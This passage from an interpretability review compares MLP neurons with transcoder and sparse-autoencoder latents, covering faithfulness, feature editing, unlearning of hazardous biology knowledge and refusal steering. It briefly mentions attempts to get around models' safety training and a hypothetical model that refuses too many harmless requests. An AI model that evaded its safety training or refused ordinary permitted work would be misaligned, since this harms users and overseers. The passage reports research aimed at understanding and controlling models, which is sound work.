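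The researchers call the "6 and 9" latent a lookup-table feature because it works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Interventions mostly supported their account. When they reversed the activations of the latents for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. When they reversed the latents for the final 9, it answered 91, but by the same reasoning it should have answered 92.

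Why would a transcoder learn a table? Before its threshold, a latent's input is a sum of one contribution from each number, $f(a,b)=\alpha(a)+\beta(b)+c$. It follows that

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4).$$

A latent for "the sum is 5" must be active on both pairs on the left, which makes the left side positive. It must therefore also be active on at least one pair on the right, even though those pairs add up to 4 and 6. So a single latent can't detect a sum directly, and the transcoder needs an intermediate step such as the table. Ordinary neurons have the same limitation, although gated ones can avoid it by multiplying.

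The original model may use a simpler method. Lindsey and colleagues cite research suggesting that language models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. Suppose the last digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36° apart on a circle. Then 6 is at 216° and 9 is at 324°. Adding the angles gives 540°, which is equivalent to 180°, the position of 5. This rule works for all 100 pairs of digits, whereas a table needs an entry for each pair. The table gives the right answers and predicts the effects of many interventions, so it isn't false, but it may present a general rule as a list of unrelated facts.

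This kind of fragmentation also occurs outside arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. The latents also became less general as the transcoder grew. The researchers usually deal with this by grouping related latents by hand.

Lindsey and colleagues propose replacing the transcoder's latents with whole linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time:

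$$f(x)=\sum_t \phi(e_t\cdot x-b_t)\,U_tV_t\,x .$$

Here $\phi$ is an activation function such as ReLU, $e_t$ and $b_t$ determine when transformation $t$ is active, and the matrices $U_t$ and $V_t$ determine what it does. A transformation can add a different vector for each input, whereas a transcoder latent always adds the same direction. In the circle example, a transformation that is active when the second number ends in 9 could rotate *any* first digit by 324°, so ten transformations could replace 100 table entries.

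With the same number of active units, the smallest of these mixtures had a lower error on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. The comparison somewhat favours the mixtures, because one active transformation can do much more than one active latent, which also makes it harder to understand. Lindsey and colleagues found it easy to see when a transformation is active but difficult to work out what it does, and some transformations seemed redundant. They also note that poor tuning may have worsened the largest transcoders' results.

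### Why low error does not establish faithfulness

Many different functions can agree on the same training data. A transcoder with no error on that data could still compute the layer's output differently from the layer itself, and it would then give wrong predictions for unfamiliar inputs and for interventions.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrates this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input. The layer does so with two ReLU neurons per number:

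$$y_i=\text{ReLU}(x_i)+\text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with a 1 in each of the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned an extra latent for this repeated input, and the ordinary latents for those three positions shifted so that they stayed inactive on it. The original layer does not treat this input specially.

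The sparsity penalty is again responsible, because it is lower for one active latent than for three. Suppose the extra latent has the activation $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated input (1, 1, 1) it gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If the first number drops to 0.9, the layer's output is (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The error on the repeated input is zero, but the explanation of it is wrong, because each output seems to depend on all three inputs.

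A faithful transcoder should respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does. The Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output changes with each input, describes these responses. Olah added a penalty for differences between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's, and the extra latent disappeared, although some other latents were still slightly off. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match, because superposition probably adds small effects to a real layer's Jacobian that aren't worth reproducing. Lindsey and colleagues compared Jacobians in the 18-layer language model and found that larger transcoders matched the original layer less well, even though they generally have lower reconstruction error.

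Cross-layer transcoders can also misdescribe a computation because their latents can skip intermediate layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a small logical model whose true computation is known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still matched the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues suspect something similar in a prompt about capital cities. In transcoders trained on separate layers, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer, but the cross-layer transcoder assigned all the Copenhagen activity to the first layer. Its shorter account is easier to read, but it hides the interaction between the two concepts if that interaction really occurs in the model.

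Ameisen and colleagues also measured faithfulness more broadly by making the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected version they use to study a single prompt. One layer after a change, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The effects diverged further over later layers, more in size than in direction.

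## Whether MLP neurons need to be disentangled

A layer's own neurons have no reconstruction error, need no extra training and don't depend on a dictionary's random seed. Researchers accepted the faults of learned dictionaries because neurons seemed much worse. That view rests partly on the 2023 ratings, in which the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In 2026, several teams retested neurons with newer models and better methods, and the neurons did far better.

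### A small circuit for subject-verb agreement

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. The model should prefer *have* to *has* after "The secretaries near the cars", and the reverse after "The secretary near the cars". The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the score of the right verb form minus the score of the wrong one. They then kept the top-ranked neurons, which they call a circuit, and set the others to their average activations.

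Let $m(C)$ be the score difference with only the circuit intact, $m(M)$ the difference in the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference with every neuron at its average. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

If the difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything averaged and 3.6 with the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ran the opposite test, averaging out the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone, which should remove the preference for the right verb. About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control its choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits built from the latents of public SAEs were no smaller.

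Earlier comparisons had found neurons far worse than SAE latents. Arora and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that those comparisons treated the entries of the layer's *output* vector as the neurons. A neuron with activation $a_i$ adds $a_iv_i$ to the output, and most of the 4,096 entries of $v_i$ will not be zero. Preserving that neuron's effect while averaging out everything else therefore requires keeping either a single activation or thousands of output entries. The nonlinearity also gives training a reason to align features with neurons, but not with output entries. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

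The second reason is the method for estimating contributions. Integrated gradients, the usual choice, averages the gradient over several points between two versions of a sentence. The researchers replaced it with RelP, which needs only one gradient and treats attention patterns, normalisation and the switch-like part of Swish as constants. A gated neuron still multiplies two terms, so RelP halves the gradient there to avoid counting the product twice. If the terms are 3 and 2, the product is 6, but each term times its gradient is also 6, so without the halving the contributions would add up to 12. With RelP, neurons caught up with SAE latents.

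A small circuit shows where a computation happens, but it doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and Korean text could belong to this circuit, because the test sentences contain no Korean.

Arora and colleagues also asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 neurons with high estimated contributions, they picked 23 with meaningful labels and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made it name the capitals of other states. Anthropic researchers had used a cross-layer transcoder to find matching groups in a different model. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons by hand, so this example provides little information about the other 234.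 They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to read easily.

### Transcoder latents that match neurons

If neurons are already good units, a transcoder might learn copies of them. Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski tested this in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* by comparing the weights of 13 public transcoders with those of the original neurons.

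They first had to give each gated neuron a single input direction, like a latent's encoder weights. When the gate is well open, Swish barely changes its input, so

$$a_i\approx(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x),\qquad \nabla a_i\approx(u_i\cdot x)\,g_i+(g_i\cdot x)\,u_i .$$

If both dot products equal 3, the activation grows fastest along $g_i+u_i$. If the gate's dot product is 3 and the other is −3, the activation is negative, and its size grows fastest along $g_i-u_i$. A gated neuron therefore acts like two units: a positive pole with input direction $g_i+u_i$ that adds $v_i$, and a negative pole with input direction $g_i-u_i$ that adds $-v_i$.

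Shabalin and Piotrowski count a latent as a match if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both have a cosine similarity above a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron. Two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so matches are very unlikely to be chance. In most of the transcoders, the matching latents also form a visibly separate cluster. But a match need not be an exact copy, because when two vectors have a similarity of 0.7, only about half of one's squared length lies along the other's direction.

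The table shows how common matches are. The middle columns use a threshold of 0.6 at a single layer two thirds of the way through the model. The last column uses 0.7 and averages over the first and second halves of the layers.

| Model | Matches among all latents | Matches among active latents | Matches among active latents, first half → second half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 27% → 48% |
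| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 22% → 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 12% → 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 22% → 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 26% → 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 46% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (33,000 latents) | 39.4% | 64.9% | 24% → 34% |

Matching latents are a minority of the dictionary, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as the others. In late layers they often make up around half of all activity. This share depends heavily on the threshold, the layer and the training method. In TopK transcoders that the researchers trained for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, matching latents made up only 13–25% of activity.

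A match also doesn't make the latent and the neuron interchangeable. In the Gemma Scope transcoder for that layer, the typical matching latent was active about a third as often as its neuron. The latent may be omitting weak, mixed activations, which would be an improvement on the neuron, or it may be missing cases that the model uses.

### Do the other latents describe the layer?

The latents that match no neuron could be the most valuable, since they might be features that the model stores across several neurons. If they are real, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should find them again. Shabalin and Piotrowski ran this test on the same layer, which has 10,240 neurons and so 20,480 poles.

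| Transcoder | Latents found again with another seed | How many of those match a neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK, 32,000 latents | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| TopK, 256,000 latents | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| TopK, 1 million latents | 22,000 | 10,500 |
| JumpReLU, 262,000 latents | 67,000 | at most 13,000 |

Neurons account for much of what is reproducible in the TopK transcoders. Enlarging the dictionary from 256,000 latents to a million added few stable ones. According to the abstract, only latents that match neurons correspond stably to something in the layer. The JumpReLU result doesn't fit that claim, because at least 54,000 of its reproducible latents match no neuron. The researchers don't explain those latents. They could be real combinations of neurons, or the loss could favour the same artificial combinations in every run, as it does with absorption.

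The layer's Jacobian, which describes how the layer responds to small changes in its input, provides separate evidence. In layer 22, the Gemma Scope transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the layer's. The similarity was the same using only the matching latents, and about 0.05 using only the others.

This test doesn't automatically favour copies of single neurons. Suppose three neurons are active, with perpendicular input directions, perpendicular MLP vectors and equal slopes. A latent that copies one neuron and a latent that combines all three equally both have a similarity of $1/\sqrt3\approx0.58$ with the layer's Jacobian. If most of the unmatched latents were simple combinations of active neurons, they should have scored higher. However, the test covers only small changes, and the researchers didn't check whether larger interventions have the same effects in the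 transcoder and the original layer.

They found another warning sign in the TopK transcoders' encoder weights. Latents that match neurons had moved far from their random starting directions, but the others still had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active latents had moved a lot, whether or not they matched a neuron. When the researchers started a TopK transcoder's encoder at the neurons' input directions, the share of latents with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Very different dictionaries can therefore fit the layer equally well, so the number of matches depends on how the transcoder is trained as well as on the model.

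A case study on addition does use larger interventions. Other researchers had traced two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B mainly to 28 neurons in one layer that respond periodically to numbers, much like the circles described earlier. Setting those neurons to zero lowered accuracy from about 94% to 24%. In a public transcoder for the same layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 latents that write to the same part of the output, 63 of which closely match neurons. Removing those 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and removing the other 24 had no noticeable effect, but removing all 87 lowered it to 30.6%. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 an artefact of training, but this result suggests that they contribute when the other 63 are removed.

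### How much the weak activations matter

Even if most neurons are readable, nobody can read ten thousand of them on every token, so neurons are only practical if a few strong ones do most of the work. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by keeping the strongest 32 to 128 poles in a layer and setting the rest to zero. On its own this badly damaged the predictions of Gemma 3 4B. They then trained a matrix $W$ to correct the layer's output, which amounts to adjusting every neuron's MLP vector:

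$$W\sum_i a_iv_i=\sum_i a_i\,(Wv_i).$$

With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than they did with transcoders, although the transcoders reconstructed the output vector more accurately. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions. However, the comparison gives the neurons an advantage, because the researchers fitted $W$ partly to preserve those predictions, whereas the usual transcoder loss does not include them.

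In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire found that strong activations were enough without any correction. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

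On the hypothetical scaling curve from the previous section, raising a loss of 2 by 2.9% gives the loss of a model trained with only about 31% of the compute, although the abstract calls this effect modest. The effect could be larger on rare kinds of text.

The figure also leaves out Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's shared expert, a part of the layer that is active on every token and that Tigges and colleagues left untouched. According to inneratom-ai, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons when the shared expert is included. Ranking all the neurons together lowers that share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

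Ordinary, dense models need more neurons. inneratom-ai tested 23 open models with the same loss limit. To stay within it, the smallest dense Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons and the largest had to keep 21.5%, or about 286,000 neurons per token (4,600 per layer). Transcoders typically use fewer than a hundred latents per layer, though researchers don't hold them to the same loss limit. Sparse neurons are therefore a good starting point for studying a particular task, where most of the active neurons are irrelevant, but they don't yet give a readable account of everything a large dense model does on a token.

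### What counts as one job

The case that neurons are readable also depends on how many unrelated jobs each one has. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles had a single main job, including those that also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% had two related jobs, and he could not yet explain the remaining 2–4%.

His argument starts with image models, where researchers first described superposition. In 2019, he and a colleague found a network in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed later neurons read it back out. He now reports that nothing in the network reads that combination. He also retrained the model with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the original's last-layer neurons had been easily interpretable, but in the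 new version 99–100% were.

Cammarata also varied the size of these networks and found that neurons in smaller ones covered broader concepts. A smaller network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence against superposition in these image models, because if networks packed unrelated features together when they ran short of neurons, the smaller ones should have had more arbitrary mixtures. Language might be different, because it contains a huge number of rare items, such as names and fixed phrases, that don't fit neatly into a broader concept.

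He attributes much of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related cases. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last cases would call the neuron polysemantic. A dictionary might give each case its own latent, which would make the latents easier to label but lose the connection between the cases.

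Tigges and colleagues define a neuron's job by how the model uses the neuron. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then cluster these connections into "modes". Most neurons have only one mode, or one that matters far more than the rest. Inputs that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the model processes them in the same way, so counting modes can give a neuron fewer jobs than counting by what the texts have in common.

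They also used AI agents to write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but this test was fairly easy because the alternatives were random texts. The other tests were harder. Replacing an ablated neuron's activations with ones predicted from its description reversed 73% of the recoverable damage, though only for strong activations. They could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in ten billion tokens.

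Nearly all of this evidence is about strong activations. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons that respond to a single thing depends on how one counts weak activations and what one regards as a single thing. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He thinks weak activations are mostly responses to related topics.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results are less favourable to neurons. They showed Claude Haiku 4.5 ten passages for one unit and ten for another, then asked it which unit a further passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder latents when each unit's ten passages came from its strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. The Pythia neuron whose strongest activations were nearly all on "Schönhe" shows how this can happen. Zeroing weak activations may do little harm on average,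 but a model could still depend on many of them together to recognise a rare phrase.

The choice of text could matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is most useful for predicting what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so the results need testing on unusual inputs. It suggests gibberish, prompts with a new pattern that the model must learn on the spot, and attempts to get around the model's safety training. Dictionaries can also fail on unusual inputs, as the error nodes on the scrambled malware request showed.

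### What neurons write

A neuron with many kinds of input can still have a simple output, because it always adds the same vector or its negative. Shone and Dunlap therefore looked at both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the model's output. The *John* neuron described earlier, for example, has two unrelated kinds of input but makes the same contribution in both cases.

They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than that 99% of neurons are monosemantic, because it concerns only what a neuron adds on a particular occasion. The *John* neuron counts as contributing one concept even though its inputs have little in common. Someone who wants to know what the input text is about still has to look at other neurons.

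Shone and Dunlap also moved a neuron's output to other layers to test whether it means the same thing throughout the model, and found that it kept roughly the same meaning in most of them. If this holds generally, copying a feature from layer to layer is less of an obstacle to following a computation through neurons.

Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign that individual neurons are uninformative. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons without any of them being an arbitrary mixture, just as the weekday latents draw on groups of neurons with recognisable roles. This means superposition isn't the only possible reason changing one neuron has little effect.

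### Where dictionaries still have an advantage

Dictionaries most clearly outperform neurons at recognising specific phrases in early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski first repeated Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 classification tasks with single units. Neurons did slightly better than transcoder latents in all eight models, except on tasks that involved two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore collected 1,500 such phrases, along with harder negative examples that contained only one of the two words.

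In the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B, the best single latents reached an average AUC of 0.96–0.99, compared with 0.85–0.89 for the best single neurons. Eight neurons together reached 0.98–0.99. The passage that activated each chosen unit most strongly contained the phrase for 75.6% of the latents and 0.0% of the neurons. This fits the earlier finding that several neurons together identify "social security" although none is dedicated to it. It is some of the best evidence that language models use superposition, though the researchers are unsure whether the model treats such phrases as units.

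The advantage depends on the type of dictionary. In Qwen 3 4B, the phrase appeared for 21.7% of the latents from a Matryoshka transcoder, 2.6% of those from an ordinary TopK transcoder, and 0.6% of neurons.

Dictionaries generally seem to help more in early layers. When the researchers used transcoders to trace how models reach a prediction, latents that match neurons made up at most 33% of the units in the first third of layers and about 40% or more in the last third. This could mean that early neurons are more polysemantic, although training and starting weights also affect how many early latents match neurons.

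Late layers still contain some mixtures that a transcoder can separate. For example, Gemma 3 4B uses three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 to translate the Russian word for "red". The transcoder has latents that each combine two to four neurons and respond only to red. This is a single example, but it shows how a dictionary can help when the strong neurons are ambiguous on their own.

Transcoders also reconstruct a layer's output more accurately than a similar number of neurons. This helps with tracing a particular prompt, because less of the computation ends up in error nodes. With 10 to 100 units per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders did better than neurons by this measure, but TopK transcoders did not.

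Mixture-of-experts models probably need dictionaries less. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that their neurons are significantly less polysemantic than those of dense models and proposes treating a whole expert as an interpretable unit. In the phrase test, the neurons of one such model, Gemma 4 26B, matched the phrase 20.1% of the time, close to the Matryoshka transcoder's figure for Qwen. The router could account for part of this selectivity, since a neuron that receives only some kinds of text has fewer chances to respond to unrelated things. When inneratom-ai grouped tokens by simple clustering instead of by the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective as they did with the router's groups.

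Training a good dictionary is also harder for these models because they have so many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against any transcoder with fewer than four latents per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. This threshold also rules out the smaller Llama Scope transcoders, which have 33,000 latents for 14,336 neurons.

For a known task in the middle or late layers of a recent model, it makes sense to start with the neurons, splitting each by sign into two poles and ranking the poles by their effect on the output. A dictionary is more promising for rare phrases, early layers, or cases where the relevant neurons respond to several things. Any new dictionary should have to beat the strongest 64 or so neuron poles on its intended task, because most earlier comparisons used weaker neuron baselines.

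## What a feature must satisfy to be a unit for editing

A latent or neuron needs more than a clear label to serve as a unit for deleting or strengthening one concept in a model. It must meet three conditions. *Coverage* means changing the unit changes the concept everywhere the model represents it. *Specificity* means the change leaves everything else as it was. *Mediation* means the change works through the computation the model normally uses for that concept, so there is some reason to expect the same result on untested inputs.

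Suppose a model refuses too many harmless requests. If an edit stops it from refusing anything, coverage is complete but specificity is poor, because the model should still refuse harmful requests. If the edit works in English but not in French, coverage is incomplete. An edit could also push the model into a state it never normally reaches, where it happens to answer the test questions. This edit would fail on mediation, and we couldn't predict how the model would respond to other prompts.

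### What an ablation leaves behind

Let the unit vector $d$ be the direction of the concept to remove, and let latent $j$ have activation $z_j$ and direction $\hat d_j$. If researchers add the dictionary's reconstruction error back after the edit, ablating the latent subtracts only its own contribution from the activation vector $h$. The strength of the concept that remains is

$$d\cdot(h-z_j\hat d_j)=d\cdot h-z_j\,(d\cdot\hat d_j).$$

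A latent covers a concept completely only if subtracting the latent's contribution removes the whole concept from every input that contains it. Shrinkage, the underestimation of a feature's strength, is enough to prevent that. If a latent has an activation of 2.5 for a feature of strength 3, subtracting it leaves 0.5 behind, even if its direction matches the feature's exactly.

Absorption leaves much more. In the earlier example, the specific latent supplies $d_1+d_2$ by itself whenever the specific feature $d_2$ accompanies the general feature $d_1$. Someone who wants to remove only the general feature would get these results:

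| Input | Desired result | Ablating the general latent, without absorption | Ablating the general latent, with absorption | Ablating both latents, with absorption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $d_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $d_1+d_2$ | $d_2$ | $d_2$ | $d_1+d_2$ | 0 |

With absorption, ablating the general latent leaves all of $d_1$ in the joint input, because the latent's activation there is already zero. Ablating the specific latent as well removes $d_1$, but also removes $d_2$, which should stay. No choice of latents to ablate gives the desired result on both inputs.

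Setting the general latent to −1 would turn $d_1+d_2$ into $d_2$, but it would also turn $d_1$ into $-d_1$. Some editing rules change a latent only when it is active, and these would leave the joint input unchanged because the general latent is inactive there.

When absorption is partial, ablating the general latent leaves part of the concept behind. On the joint input, the ablation leaves $\delta d_1+d_2$, where $\delta$ is the amount of absorption. In the two toy experiments described earlier, about 78% and 33% of the general feature would survive. If the specific feature is present in a fifth of the general feature's cases, a test on typical examples could show complete removal even though the concept remains in that fifth.

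Splitting also leaves coverage incomplete, but more searching can fix this. If a dictionary has one latent for each day of the week and no general weekday latent, ablating only five of the seven misses the other two days. Ablating all seven removes the weekday component everywhere, along with the information about which day it is. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) similarly reports that choosing only the latents with the highest statistical scores for a behaviour was not the best strategy for steering. Latents whose directions were close to a probe's had similar steering effects, which suggests that adding split latents to the selection can help.

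Merged latents mainly break specificity. The hedged latent described earlier uses $0.96\,d_1+0.29\,d_2$ as both its direction and its encoder weights. On an input with only $d_1$, ablating it leaves $0.09\,d_1-0.28\,d_2$. The edit removes most of the target but adds a negative amount of a concept that wasn't there. On an input with both concepts, ablation leaves $-0.19\,d_1+0.63\,d_2$, so the edit removes too much of the target and over a third of the neighbouring concept. Composition, as in the "blue square" latent, breaks both conditions.

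An MLP dictionary's coverage is also limited because its latents describe only what one layer adds to the residual stream. If the stream already contains a concept at strength 2 and the layer adds 1, perfectly ablating the layer's contribution still leaves 2, and later layers may add more.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Detection depends on a latent's encoder weights, while editing depends on its decoder direction, so a latent can work well for one but poorly for the other. For example, it may track a concept reliably even though its decoder direction has little effect on later layers.

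Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish "input features", which activate on a clear pattern in the text, from "output features", which have a clear effect on what the model writes. One latent was strongly active on tokens such as "primary" and had an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it had no meaningful effect until the strength was so high that the model only repeated "school", as if completing "primary school". Another latent, with an output score of 0.81, steered the model into coherent text about its concept. Researchers usually choose latents by the texts that activate them, which favours input features, although editing needs output features.

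Labels based on the tokens a latent promotes can mislead too. A report in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* describes groups of three to five latents with similar descriptions, of which only one steers the model on a given prompt. For a question about the colour of a sapphire, three latents seemed to be about blue, judging by the tokens they promote, but one was active on text that was not specifically about blue.

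Some latents hardly respond to steering. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) selected latents that were more active on a task than on neutral text and discarded those with almost no effect on the output. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the remaining latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 still couldn't be steered at any strength tested.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation based on experiments with four models. It treats the causal effect of a direction as the product of the three factors in its title, so an edit does little if any of them is near zero. Later layers are sensitive to only a small set of directions, which changes with the context. Interventions mostly promote outputs that the context already supports, and the directions that promote a concept differ a lot between contexts. Removing the parts of the probes that predicted a concept but had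 no causal effect improved median steering by 29% and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. Much of what makes a direction a good detector can therefore be useless for control.

This context dependence is a problem for any fixed direction, including an MLP vector. A dictionary without splitting, absorption or merging could still contain latents that control a concept in one sentence but not in another.

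### Changing a city's country but not its continent

*Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested coverage and specificity together. GPT-2 small can name the country and continent of certain cities. If some latents encode the country and others encode the continent, copying the country latents from Tokyo to Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

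Chaudhary and Geiger worked on the residual stream at the city's token, using 40 single-token cities. For each set of units, they trained a mask to select which ones to copy from the second city, with the desired answers as the training signal. They compared four public SAEs with two alternatives. The baseline was the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call "neurons" although they are not MLP neurons. The upper reference point was distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses the desired answers to learn new directions as well as the mask.

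The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the aim was to change the country and keep the continent.

| Units copied | Layer 1: country changed | Layer 1: continent kept | Layer 5: country changed | Layer 5: continent kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 96 | 46 | 97 | 49 |
| OpenAI's TopK SAE | 95 | 51 | 88 | 53 |
| Bloom's ReLU SAE | 49 | 36 | 79 | 48 |
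| Two Apollo SAEs, trained partly on the model's output | 84–86 | 24–33 | 66 | 22 |
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 98 | 91 |

The best SAE did about as well as the coordinates, and the other SAEs did worse. The two percentages average 70–73% for the best SAE, 71–73% for the coordinates and 94% for DAS. The reverse task, changing the continent and keeping the country, gave almost the same averages.

A score near 70 may mean that the units separate almost nothing. Suppose 45% of the city pairs share a continent. Copying the entire vector would change the country every time, and the continent would stay the same for those 45%, giving an average of 72.5. Copying nothing would score about the same when the task is to change the continent and keep the country. The coordinate masks came close to these extremes, copying 89% of the coordinates at layer 1 to change the country and 12% to change the continent. The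 masks for the best SAE copied roughly 70% of the active latents to change the country and roughly a third to change the continent.

Reconstruction error probably accounts for much of the rest. At layer 5, just replacing the vector with its reconstruction preserved 88% of the model's knowledge of the cities for OpenAI's SAE and 77% for Bloom's. The country changed correctly at nearly the same rates, 88% and 79%. Adding the error back might therefore help change the country, but there is little reason to think it would help keep the continent.

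DAS shows that country and continent can have separate directions. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities and DAS had far more freedom to fit them. Even so, an SAE with latents along those directions could have done as well as DAS.

### Suppressing knowledge while the model runs

Removing a whole area of knowledge needs much broader coverage than changing one city. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two Gemma chat models with about 2 billion parameters each. They used the biology part of WMDP, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. To exclude lucky guesses, they tested only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. The older model, Gemma 2B, scored 44% overall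 but answered only 172 questions correctly in every order.

Their first experiment used a latent from layer 9 of that model's residual stream, which is active on text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, the model chose the right answer, A, with a probability above 0.99. Setting the latent to zero made no noticeable difference. The probability of A began to fall when the researchers set the latent to between −10 and −15 wherever it was active. At about −20, the model chose C with a probability above 0.99.

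A latent's activation is never negative in normal use, and this one's highest value on the biology questions was 10.88. Setting it to −20 therefore does far more than remove the latent's contribution. Wherever the latent is active, the edit subtracts more than 20 units along its direction, and at the highest activation it subtracts almost 31. The edit may need to be this large to overwrite relevant information that ablation leaves behind in other latents, the reconstruction error or later layers.

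Confidently choosing C also doesn't fit a model that has lost the knowledge, which should guess and get at most 6 of the 24 orders right. For this question, the edit made the model wrong in 19 of the 24 orders, which is close to that standard, but the number ranged from 2 to 24 across latents and questions.

This single edit had small side effects. Accuracy on unrelated questions about history, geography, computing and ageing didn't fall until the setting went below −30. Editing some randomly chosen latents that were active on the same question also made the model answer wrongly, but did much more damage elsewhere.

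Farrell and colleagues then edited 10, 20 or 50 latents at once at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. They picked latents that were often active on hazardous biology text and rarely active on Wikipedia text. They compared these edits with RMU, a fine-tuning method that disrupts the model's activations on the unwanted topic while trying to preserve them on other text. At similar levels of unlearning, the SAE edits did more harm than RMU on the unrelated questions but seemed to raise the loss on ordinary web text less. Both can be true because the edits do nothing on text where the selected latents are inactive, which is probably most web text. When a latent is wrongly active on a history question, however, the edit changes the model's activations by a very large amount.

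RMU has its own peculiarities. After RMU, the older Gemma model answered "A" on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) provides another example of poor specificity. Amplifying latents for refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it better at resisting attempts to get around its safety training, including attacks spread over several messages. But it also made the model perform worse on general benchmarks.

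### Steering towards a concept

Steering is easier than removal in that one effective direction is enough to make a model write about baseball, even if the dictionary has many other baseball latents. Absorption and splitting should therefore matter less for steering. Steering results are still the largest source of evidence on whether latents control what their labels describe.

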